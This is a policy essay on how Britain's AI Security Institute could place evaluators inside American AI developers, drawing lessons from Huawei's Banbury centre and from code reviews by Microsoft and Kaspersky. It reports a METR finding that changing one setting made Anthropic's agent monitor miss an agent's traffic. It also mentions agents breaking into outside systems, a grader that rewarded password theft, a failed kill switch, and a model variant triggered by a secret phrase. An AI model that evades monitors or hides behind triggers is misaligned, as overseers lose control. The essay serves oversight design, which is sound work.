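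Some of the most useful findings came from visits to China. In Shenzhen in September 2017, NCSC staff found that Huawei was not properly controlling some security-critical software from other suppliers. In Shanghai in June 2018, Huawei described its process for managing such software and presented evidence that it followed it. The NCSC then chose OpenSSL as a test and asked for searches of the live development database. The searches showed that Huawei allowed its products to use an unmanageable number of OpenSSL versions, including some with known flaws.

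This supports sending AI evaluators to a developer's premises. The Banbury staff had the source code, but the visitors to Shanghai could choose a question on the spot and watch the company's own system produce the answer. They might have been able to do this by video call, although the board said the location made it possible to have engineers on hand. An evaluator in San Francisco could similarly pick one safety test and ask to see every result the developer had recorded for it.

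### What happened after Britain decided to remove Huawei

In May 2019 the United States put Huawei on its Entity List, which restricts exports to listed companies. The United States later added Huawei's British arm, including the Banbury centre, which then had trouble obtaining some of its testing tools. American sanctions were hampering a British security programme that both Britain and Huawei wanted to continue.

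In January 2020 Britain decided to let Huawei keep a restricted role in its networks, partly on condition that the centre's work continued. In May the United States tightened its rules on products made abroad with American technology. The NCSC feared that this would prevent it from giving enough assurance about some Huawei products, since the company was replacing American components. On 14 July the government announced that operators must remove Huawei equipment from 5G networks by the end of 2027.

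The centre stayed open after the decision because older Huawei equipment remained in use. In November 2020 Huawei and the NCSC moved it to a new company, Cyber Security Evaluations Limited, which was not on the Entity List. Huawei still owned and paid for it, according to Capacity Media's *Try harder disappointed UK cyber security report tells Huawei*. The board expected operators to submit far fewer new products. It also complained that a contractual matter had limited the NCSC's choice of products for the centre to examine.

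Less is known about the centre's later work. City AM's *Dorries blamed as Huawei watchdog report goes unpublished for two years*, citing The Telegraph, reports that culture secretary Nadine Dorries decided not to publish the board's next report. The centre was still working at the time, but Total Telecom's *Concerns raised over government transparency relating to Huawei* could not establish whether the board was still producing reports. An agreement on AI evaluators could prevent this by setting a publication date that ministers cannot postpone indefinitely.

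### Microsoft's and Kaspersky's code reviews

Microsoft started its Government Security Program in January 2003, when some governments were considering replacing Windows with free software whose code anyone could read. Russia, China, Britain and NATO joined that year. Approved officials could read Windows source code but not change it, and could visit Microsoft's headquarters to discuss it with the company's engineers. From 2014 Microsoft opened "transparency centres" in Redmond, Brussels, Beijing, Singapore and Brasília, where officials could inspect code on site but not take copies away.

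No participating government seems to have published anything like the Banbury reports, so it is hard to tell whether these reviews found serious flaws. The reviews also did not guarantee trust. China barred Windows 8 from central government purchases in 2014, 11 years after joining the programme. Microsoft later produced a special edition of Windows 10 for the Chinese government, which is better evidence of China's power as a customer than of the value of reading code.

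Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company, offered code reviews after the US government ordered federal agencies to remove its products in September 2017. It opened its first review centre in Zurich in 2018 and later added others, including in Madrid and São Paulo. Government agencies and corporate customers can visit, and Kaspersky does not appear to have published a full list of the states that have done so. Visitors can choose between a general briefing and progressively deeper reviews of the source code, which they may read but not copy. They can also have Kaspersky's software built from source and compare it with the public version, a check that Huawei struggled to provide.

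The United States still banned sales of Kaspersky's software in 2024, mainly because the Russian government could compel the company to help it. No code review could remove that concern, since antivirus software updates constantly and Russia could order a harmful update after the inspectors had left. A review of an AI model has the same limit if the developer can replace the model afterward.

### Is the model that evaluators tested the one customers use?

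An AI evaluator has an advantage over the Banbury staff, who read source code and had to connect it to a binary. She can test the weights, which are what the developer's computers run. But she still needs to check whether the training records she reads belong to the model, and whether the weights she tested are in the service that customers use.

She cannot check the training records by retraining the whole model, because a full run costs too much and small differences in the order in which chips do their arithmetic can make two runs produce different results. But she could rerun parts of the training. Suppose the developer saves a checkpoint at the end of each of 100 stretches of training and gives her its hash at the time. She later picks ten stretches at random, reruns each from its starting checkpoint with the recorded data, and checks that the result is close to the next checkpoint.

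If the developer had falsified the records of five stretches, she would have about a 42% chance of picking at least one. The reruns would use a tenth of the original computing power, which is a lot for a check that would probably miss the fraud. The method works better if she already suspects a particular stretch, such as the weeks in which a model began giving deceptive answers.

She could compare hashes to check whether the public service uses the weights she tested. But developers often reduce the weights' numerical precision before release to make the model cheaper to run, and this changes the hash even if the model behaves almost identically. Like the Banbury staff, she would then have to show that two different files are equivalent. She could run the developer's conversion program on the checkpoint she tested and compare the result with the released file.

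An AI service's behaviour depends on hidden instructions, filters and tools as well as the model's weights, and a developer may give different customers different versions. The Banbury centre had to examine five versions of one 5G base station for four operators. An AI evaluator should therefore record the whole configuration she tested.

The evaluator also needs evidence from the servers. Some chips can produce a signed statement of the software they have loaded, which she can check remotely. This is harder to fake than a developer's assurance, but it covers only the machines that produce such statements. A developer could run the tested model on those machines and send some customers' requests to other machines.

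Anonymous checks through ordinary customer accounts could help catch a developer that substitutes a different model. Suppose the developer sends 1% of requests to the substitute, and each check can tell the two models apart. The chance that 300 random checks all miss it is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. In practice an evaluator would need many more checks, because a model's answers vary and a single answer rarely identifies the model. Even thousands of checks could miss a version that behaves differently only when a user types a secret phrase.

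### Bringing the model to the evaluators

Huawei sent its code to the Banbury centre, in the inspectors' country, instead of hosting the inspectors in its own. AISI could propose a similar arrangement, in which an American developer installs a copy of its model at a secure site in England. British security teams and Huawei's headquarters both had to approve the Banbury building before it could hold the code, and an AI site would also need approval from both sides.

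AISI's evaluators would then need no American visas and would perform no official acts in the United States. They could also keep their test questions secret if Britain controlled the computers. But the engineers and live development systems would remain in California, so the arrangement would work better for testing the model than for investigating how the company made it.

A secure site also has practical drawbacks. It would need enough specialised chips to run the model, and staff could not do the most sensitive work from home. The pandemic kept many Banbury staff out of their building in 2020, which helps explain why they evaluated only 24 products that year, down from 42.

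The main obstacle to sending weights to England is that it counts as an export, for which the US Commerce Department could require a licence at any time. The United States did not stop Microsoft from showing Windows code to officials in Beijing, but an advanced model's weights would be far more dangerous if they leaked. If Washington banned a placed evaluator, the model would still be in San Francisco, but if the model were already in England, Washington would have to rely on Britain to return or delete it.

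The developer could encrypt the weights and keep the key in California, so that the site's computers would need the developer's permission each time they loaded the model. The US government might then be more willing to allow the export. But it could order the developer to withhold the key, and AISI would lose access as quickly as it did in June 2026.

Britain would also have less bargaining power than it had with Huawei in 2010. Huawei accepted the centre because it wanted to sell equipment to British networks, and the government could threaten that business. AISI has no power to keep an American model off the British market, so a developer would need some other reason to send its most valuable asset abroad.

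## What would an agreement on placement have to settle, and is placement better than the alternatives?

An agreement to place British evaluators inside an American developer would have to satisfy the company and both governments, and the company or the US government could still end the placement at any time. Britain would learn more about how the company trains its models and responds to warnings than it can from London, but remote testing remains the quicker way to find out what a finished model can do.

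In a hypothetical placement, AISI wants to send six evaluators to a developer in San Francisco for four months. They would investigate whether training rewarded the company's newest model for breaking into outside systems, and what managers did when staff raised concerns. All six work for AISI, but one is also an American citizen and another is an Indian citizen on a temporary British visa.

### Permission from the US government

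Britain would first ask for a letter confirming that the US government does not object. A four-month stay that includes interviews and reports to ministers probably needs American consent, and consent covers only what it describes. The letter should therefore name the company and the six people, give the dates, and state that the team will test models, read training records and question staff.

The letter has to come from an office that can speak for the whole government. CAISI is AISI's natural partner, but the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reports that CAISI has no permanent leader. Two former officials told the AP that CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. A letter from CAISI alone would not stop the Commerce Department from imposing a licence requirement a week later. A White House letter that also bound the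 Commerce and State departments would be much safer.

The US government can block the placement at this stage by refusing or by not replying. EU and British financial regulators sometimes treat silence as consent, but the United States probably wouldn't accept that rule for its most advanced models. President Trump has dismissed the need for international guardrails on AI, according to an Associated Press report carried by WPXI. If no answer came within, say, 30 days, AISI would have to test remotely instead and could tell Parliament that it had made the request.

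Congress could make permission harder to withdraw by adding a provision for officials of allied governments to a bill like the FRONTIER Act. Goyal and colleagues list this House bill from July 2026, whose full title includes "Independent Evaluation".

### The contract with the developer

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) offers a detailed design for putting independent evaluators inside developers. It recommends giving evaluators the same access as employees who do similar work, such as internal risk assessors or senior alignment researchers. The developer would grant requests for more information unless it gave a specific reason for refusing.

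AISI's contract could adopt much of this. The developer would provide laptops, a locked room and a staff member to arrange access. Britain would pay for salaries, travel and computing. AISI would run its secret tests over its own remote connection, because the developer could read anything typed on a company laptop.

Both sides would also need legal protection. Charnock and colleagues suggest a "safe harbor", a promise by the developer not to sue evaluators for good-faith work within the agreed scope. In exchange, Britain could waive any immunity its evaluators might claim if they breached confidentiality.

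The contract should protect the developer's employees too. Two of the three researchers OpenAI fired in October 2026 believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes their account. An engineer who has read about the case will want written assurance that he cannot be fired for answering a British official's questions.

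If the developer refuses to sign, AISI could ask whether a private evaluator already working there could answer some of its questions, or it could approach another company.

### Export licences and visas

The Commerce Department should authorise each evaluator by name before anyone travels. The authorisation should cover the model, any controlled code or training methods, and the technical notes the team sends to London.

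The Indian evaluator might need a licence that his British and American colleagues would not. If Commerce refused him one, AISI would have to replace him, so it should get approval for one or two reserves at the start.

The State Department could then delay the placement by processing visas slowly. Suppose it issues four of the five visas on time and the last one six weeks late. If the contract fixes an end date, that evaluator loses about a third of her placement. The four months should therefore begin when the whole team has arrived and has working accounts.

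The American evaluator would enter on her own passport and need no visa, but AISI's lawyers would have to check whether she must notify the Attorney General that she is acting for a foreign government. The other evaluators would travel as officials but would not need diplomatic status, and having it would make the developer's confidentiality agreement harder to enforce.

Charnock and colleagues point out that even in nuclear inspection, states can accept or reject each inspector the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) proposes, partly to protect industrial secrets.

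### What the evaluators may see

A private placement in March 2026 suggests what live access could add. One METR employee spent three weeks inside Anthropic attacking the system that monitors the company's own AI agents. Charnock and colleagues report that changing a single setting made the system mislabel an agent's traffic, so monitoring missed it. METR called this flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone who did not know Anthropic's infrastructure. METR also found that the system did not cover "subagents", helpers that an agent starts for itself, and Anthropic fixed this within a day.

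The six evaluators would need similar access to find out whether the developer would notice its model attacking an outside system. The Defense Department's disclosure letters for foreign officers provide a model for a written schedule, which might contain these terms:

| Material | Terms |
|---|---|
| The new model and its saved checkpoints | Tests and analysis on company computers; no copies |
| Training tasks and grading programs | A random sample that the evaluators choose; more on request |
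| Systems that monitor the company's agents | Live tests, with advance warning to the security team |
| Records of decisions about the model | Full text, except legal advice |
| Staff who worked on the model | Private interviews, with no manager present |
| Customers' conversations; work for US intelligence agencies; unfixed flaws in US government systems | No access |

Random samples of training tasks suit both the developer and the evaluators. Charnock and colleagues note that training tasks are commercially sensitive mainly in bulk, so sharing a sample does the developer little commercial harm. Random selection also prevents the developer from choosing only its best examples.

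A disclosure letter normally requires new approval for anything it does not list, whereas Charnock and colleagues want access by default. The agreement could combine the two. The developer would have five working days to grant a request on a listed subject or explain its refusal. Anything else would need new approval from both the developer and the US government.

Either could still refuse. The evaluators would then record what they had asked for and how the refusal limited their conclusions. If the developer withheld every record of management decisions, for instance, the evaluators could report on the model's training but not on whether anyone acted on a warning.

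### What may leave the building

Weights, source code and raw training data would stay on the developer's computers. The team would send notes to London every week, once the developer had checked that they contained none of these materials. Research centres that hold health records use similar checks before anyone takes results away. The developer could delete a line of code from the notes, but not the finding that the code was faulty.

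The agreement should also name the people in London who may read the notes, such as ten AISI staff, the technology secretary and a few senior security officials. Adding a reader would require the developer's consent, except in an emergency. Britain could also give this list to the US government.

#### Intelligence agencies

The National Cyber Security Centre would be the obvious body to protect British hospitals from an attack the team had discovered. But it is part of GCHQ, which also uses software flaws to gather intelligence and has a formal process for deciding whether to disclose a flaw or keep it secret. A developer would not want its new model's weaknesses to go through that process.

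The agreement could let the centre use the team's findings to defend computer systems but forbid using them for spying or attacks. The United States could not easily check whether Britain kept this promise. If it had doubts, it would probably remove the most useful secrets from the schedule before the team arrived.

#### Parliament

A parliamentary committee would probably ask for the notes, as one asked for METR's unredacted report on Anthropic. Ministers can refuse, but they cannot sign away Parliament's right to ask. If a member of Parliament obtained a secret and read it out in the House of Commons, parliamentary privilege would protect them from being sued for it.

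Britain could offer the committee's chair a supervised reading of the full report and send classified findings to the Intelligence and Security Committee, whose members already handle secret material. The developer would need to know about both routes before it signed, or it might reasonably feel misled when a committee contacted it.

#### Freedom of information and lawsuits

The Freedom of Information Act covers records that a public body holds, including those that someone else keeps on its behalf, so it might still cover the notes if they stay on the developer's computers. The exemption for confidential information protects material that AISI received from the developer, but perhaps not the evaluators' own analysis. The exemption for commercial interests does not apply if the public interest in disclosure is stronger.

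Britain can promise to consult the developer about every request and to claim every exemption that applies, but the Information Commissioner or a court could still reject those claims.

A lawsuit could also expose notes kept in San Francisco. IT Pro reports that California has sued OpenAI and that the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". If California sued the developer in the example, the state could demand records from the company's computers, including the British team's notes.

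Courts have ordered this kind of disclosure before. Charnock and colleagues cite a case in which a federal court made the bank Capital One hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach. Britain would have a stronger claim to immunity for notes stored at its consulate, because international law protects consular archives. The agreement should require each side to tell the other about any legal demand, so that both can ask the court to keep the material confidential.

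### Personal data and trade secrets

Staff messages contain names, complaints and private details, and a transcript of an attack may identify its victims. British data protection law would apply to AISI's use of this information even in California. The developer could replace names with codes, such as "Manager 3", and reveal a name only when the evaluators needed to interview that person or warn a victim. The schedule excludes customers' conversations, which avoids the hardest privacy questions but would prevent the team from studying how the model behaves towards the public.

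Under the US Economic Espionage Act, someone who takes a trade secret without authorisation in order to benefit a foreign government can face up to 15 years in prison. An evaluator sends information to a foreign government as part of her job, so the contract must expressly authorise her to take notes.

Developers also fear that evaluators will take know-how to rivals. Charnock and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods and note that some senior American bank examiners must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised. AISI could impose a similar rule, but the rule might put off recruits who hope to work in the industry.

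Reuters reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are seeking trillion-dollar valuations in possible stock market listings. If the evaluators found a fault that could delay a product, they and their readers in London would also have to avoid trading on it or telling anyone who might.

### Publication and redaction

AISI should publish a report within 60 days of the team's return, on a date that ministers cannot postpone. The developer could request redactions to protect trade secrets, and the US government could request them to protect security. Each would have two weeks to do so. AISI would decide its own conclusions and tell readers whether a redaction affected them. This proposal largely follows Charnock and colleagues, although they want detailed reports at least every quarter.

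The developer may object that a finding is a trade secret. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that information a company regards as crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to judging a model's risk. Suppose the team discovers that a grading program rewarded the model for stealing passwords. AISI could publish that fact without explaining how the program worked. If the developer wanted that fact removed too, AISI would have to refuse, because leaving it out would mislead readers.

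Companies may still demand a veto over publication. Reuters saw a contract that barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Charnock and colleagues discuss an exit clause that would let the developer block the findings but not an announcement of the assessment's purpose and dates. They recommend against letting developers block publication.

A government evaluator would lose less by accepting such a clause than a private one would, because ministers would already have read her findings. But the public could not then judge whether the ministers had acted on them. The British government can publish a warning quickly when it wants to. In November 2026, 10 Downing Street announced that Prime Minister Andy Burnham had asked AISI to publish, that same afternoon, its letter to him about the growing risks. The letter said that current safety techniques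 have "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. A general warning like this can be published without revealing any company's secrets.

### The duty to warn

Suppose an evaluator learns from a transcript that an agent has broken into a Leeds hospital's network. She should tell the developer's head of safety and AISI's duty officer at the same time. The developer can stop the agent while the National Cyber Security Centre contacts the hospital. Her message would name the hospital and explain how the agent got in, but not how the company trained the model. Neither the developer nor the US government would have to approve it.

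Charnock and colleagues propose a slower route. Evaluators would report first to a senior employee responsible for safety, then to the board or another oversight body, and to a government only in particularly serious cases that the company had failed to address. That works for a weak safety policy, but it is too slow when a hospital is under attack. Charnock and colleagues concede that reporting to governments may be hard to arrange while assessments remain voluntary.

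The agreement needs a threshold for warnings because incidents are common. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) cites an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic are investigating tens of thousands of security incidents involving agents. The team could send an immediate warning if an agent had entered a real outside system or put someone in danger. It could report serious internal failures within a day. In September 2026, for example, an automated kill switch failed and a model ran for more than two hours before engineers stopped it. Lesser faults could wait for the weekly notes.

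If the victim were an Australian hospital, the developer might reasonably want to notify it directly. AISI could allow an hour for that and then call the Australian government itself. If the victim were an American agency, the evaluator should tell the US government first, since Britain would expect the same if the roles were reversed.

The developer cannot realistically stop an evaluator from phoning to give a warning, but it can end the placement afterwards. The contract could forbid the developer to retaliate for a warning given in good faith. If the developer retaliated anyway, Britain's main remedy would be to say publicly why its team had left.

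### Suspension and exit

The developer could suspend an evaluator at once for a security breach, such as copying files. It would have to give two weeks' notice to suspend one for any other reason. The US government might promise the same notice but would certainly keep an exception for emergencies.

If the Commerce Department sent the developer a letter in the ninth week barring foreigners from the new model, five of the evaluators would lose access that day. The American could keep using the model but would need a licence to send her technical results to London. The others could study older models and interview staff about past decisions, unless the letter also covered that work.

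If Commerce did not restore access within ten working days, the team would go home and report on what it had seen. It would keep the notes it had already sent to London, and the developer would seal the rest for two years in case evaluators could return. Britain would announce who had ended the placement, unless the US government had a specific security reason for secrecy.

No court could force the United States to readmit the team. Britain should keep the agreement separate from trade negotiations, given what happened to the Technology Prosperity Deal.

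### How this compares with published proposals

Charnock and colleagues disagree with the example about how long assessments should last. They want assessments to be continuous because a developer's models and safeguards change quickly, and they accept shorter reviews mainly as a temporary measure. A four-month placement would miss later changes. But as far as anyone knows, no government has placed a team inside a developer in another country, so both sides would learn a lot from a trial, and a fixed end date would make it easier to agree to one.

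International proposals focus more on data centres than on companies' decisions. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests trial inspections of data centres and, eventually, an International AI Agency that could set safeguards and carry out inspections. The plan would limit inspections to the largest computing clusters and protect trade secrets. According to the paper, American drug companies lobbied in the 1990s against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because they feared losing such secrets. AI developers could resist a placement agreement in the same way.

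Two other papers propose ways to verify compliance while revealing as little as possible. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) identifies more than 20 mechanisms for checking whether states follow agreed rules on models, data and code. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) finds that many mechanisms need substantial access to data centres. It recommends building AI data centres away from sensitive military sites, so that inspectors learn fewer unrelated secrets. According to the same paper, low-tech methods are likely to be critical if states need verification soon.

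These methods work best when states have already agreed on a precise rule, such as a limit on the computing power used for training. A sensor on a chip could help check compliance with that limit, but it could not show why a manager ignored a warning. The British team would investigate questions like that, so it would need to see more than a verification system would reveal.

A common standard might narrow the questions an agreement on placement has to settle. Burnham wants G20 leaders to agree on a "Manchester Compact" under which independent experts could check how developers manage risks. AISI is to publish proposed standards before the summit on 27 and 28 November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. An agreement there would give AISI a stronger case for asking to see particular records, but a team in San Francisco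 would still need American consent.

### Placement and its alternatives

Britain has four main alternatives to a placement of its own:

| Option | What Britain could learn | Who can end it | Likely delay | Main leak risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Placement | The model's behaviour, its training and the company's decisions | The developer or the US government | Months | Evaluators' notes and memories |
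| Remote access | The model's behaviour, and sometimes its internals | The developer or the US government | Days or weeks under an existing agreement | Stolen login details |
| Testing by CAISI | Whatever CAISI tests and the US government shares | The developer or the US government | Depends on the American review | The report sent to London |
| Private evaluators | Possibly as much as a placement, if their contract lets them share it | The developer | Weeks or months | Staff who move to a rival |
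| Multinational team | As much as a placement | The developer or the US government; a member can also withdraw | Probably the longest | More people and more governments |

Remote access is the best choice for testing what a model can do. AISI already uses it, and it requires no visas and lets AISI keep its test questions secret. Charnock and colleagues argue that an office is safer than a remote connection, because someone who stole an evaluator's login might be able to copy the model's weights or weaken its safeguards. That argument matters most when evaluators have access to a model's internals. If AISI only sends prompts and reads answers, a stolen login is less dangerous, and the developer can cancel it.

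A placement is more useful for studying how a company monitors its agents or responds to warnings. It also makes evaluators less dependent on artificial tests, because they can read records of what the company's agents did during ordinary work. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very hard to make test results informative beyond the settings in which researchers run the tests (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026). Even with these records, evaluators still have to predict how the next model will behave.

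If CAISI did the testing, the developer would not have to host a foreign team, but Britain would have to rely on CAISI's findings. The Associated Press reports that CAISI has stopped publishing its research, and that critics fear officials could alter or mute its findings to suit the technology industry. Britain might still receive results in private, but it could not tell whether they were complete.

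Private evaluators are the closest substitute for placement. METR already has broad access at Anthropic, and its staff avoid most of the difficulties a foreign official faces. But money can compromise private evaluators. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) warn in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that many assessors are small and may depend on the companies they assess. They compare this to Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing its accounts.

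Britain could try to persuade developers to let private evaluators warn any government whose people are in danger. This would provide one of the main benefits of a placement without Britain having to place an official there. But Britain would still learn only about what the evaluators chose to investigate, and it could not direct them to study, for example, a risk to its own hospitals.

A multinational team would give several governments the same evidence, so they would be less likely to suspect one another of hiding something. But its members would have to agree on questions, security rules and a report. If the team found a flaw that threatened one country, that country's evaluator would want to tell their government before the team had finished discussing it.

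AISI would therefore do best to keep testing models remotely and save placement for questions that require internal records or long conversations with staff. It could also start with a smaller team. One person working for METR found important flaws in three weeks, while six people working for four months would put in about 100 weeks of work between them. METR had a narrower task, but its experience suggests that a few weeks could show whether a longer stay would be worthwhile.

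### If ten states each want a desk

Cavanaugh and Camilleri count ten other countries with bodies like AISI. If each country sent six evaluators, the developer would have to host 60 foreign officials. If each team also wanted a two-hour interview with the same 20 engineers, every engineer would spend 20 hours answering questions, many of them identical.

The risk of a leak would also grow with each added team. If each team had an independent 1% chance of leaking an important secret, the chance of at least one leak from ten teams would be about 10%. The true probabilities are unknown, but a developer could reasonably refuse the tenth team even if it trusted that team as much as the first.

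The ten states could share a standard contract and a single team. Three states, rotating every year, could provide two evaluators each, and the team would send the same report to all ten. Each state could submit questions beforehand and receive urgent warnings directly. The developer would conduct only one set of interviews, but more governments would read the report.

Choosing the ten would be difficult. The United States would probably favour close allies. Minval Politika reported that when the United States restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026, the European Commission warned that such measures should not discriminate against partners. A state without a seat might also doubt that the report was complete.

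Britain has offered AISI's expertise to other countries, so AISI could examine developers on their behalf. Those countries would then have to trust Britain to pass on what AISI found, just as Britain would have to trust the United States if it relied on CAISI.

### A European team in San Francisco

An EU team would have more bargaining power than a British one, because the European Commission can fine a developer or keep its model off the European market. The visit would also be more sensitive, because staff from the Commission's AI Office could use what they saw to start a case against the company. They would clearly need American consent, and the developer would probably want its lawyers at every interview.

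Sending ENISA might be easier, because it does not supervise developers. The agreement could forbid ENISA to pass its notes to the AI Office except in an emergency. The AI Office could still use its own powers to request the same documents, so the company would not be completely protected, but the restriction might encourage engineers to talk more freely.

A team of six European evaluators could have six nationalities, and the US Commerce Department might treat each differently. The EU has a law on public access to documents, and its 27 member governments might want to read the team's report. If the team discovered a danger, ENISA could help coordinate the response, but the agreement would have to let the team warn the threatened country directly.

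The US government might be less willing to admit this team than a British one, because President Trump accuses the EU of targeting American technology companies. If the US refused, the Commission could still demand remote access to a model on the European market, a fallback that Britain lacks.

### A British or American team at a Chinese developer

Evaluators can already download the weights of DeepSeek's published models, so a placement at its offices would be useful mainly for studying unreleased models, training records and the company's decisions. The Chinese government would have to approve the visit, the transfer of data and probably each interview. Chinese officials might insist on attending the interviews, as they did when American inspectors reviewed Chinese audits.

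Evaluators would face greater personal danger in China than in San Francisco. China's counter-espionage law covers documents and data related to national security, a category broad enough to include an evaluator's notes. The agreement would need to list what evaluators may write down and guarantee that they can leave the country with it. Even then, Britain or the United States might decide the guarantee was too weak to rely on.

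An American team would also have to comply with its own country's export controls. The United States put Zhipu, another leading Chinese developer, on its Entity List in January 2025, so a team there might need a licence to bring in software or explain how to fix a flaw. If the team tested whether a model could help make a weapon, it would want to keep the questions secret from the developer. It could run those tests at home if it had the weights, but not if the model was unreleased and available only on Chinese computers.

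China would probably want something in return, such as placing its own evaluators in San Francisco. The US government would almost certainly refuse, because it fears that Chinese intelligence will obtain American models. A British team might be more acceptable to China. Cavanaugh and Camilleri argue that AISI can act as an "honest broker" because it belongs to neither AI superpower. But Britain shares intelligence with the United States, and Chinese officials would have good reason to think American agencies might learn what the team saw.

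Limited verification therefore looks more realistic in China than a long placement. Both governments could agree on one question, such as whether a developer ran a required safety test before using a new model, and on the few records needed to answer it. Evaluators might examine those records in a third country, if China allowed the records to leave. They would learn little about the company's culture or management, but neither side would have to trust the other with much.
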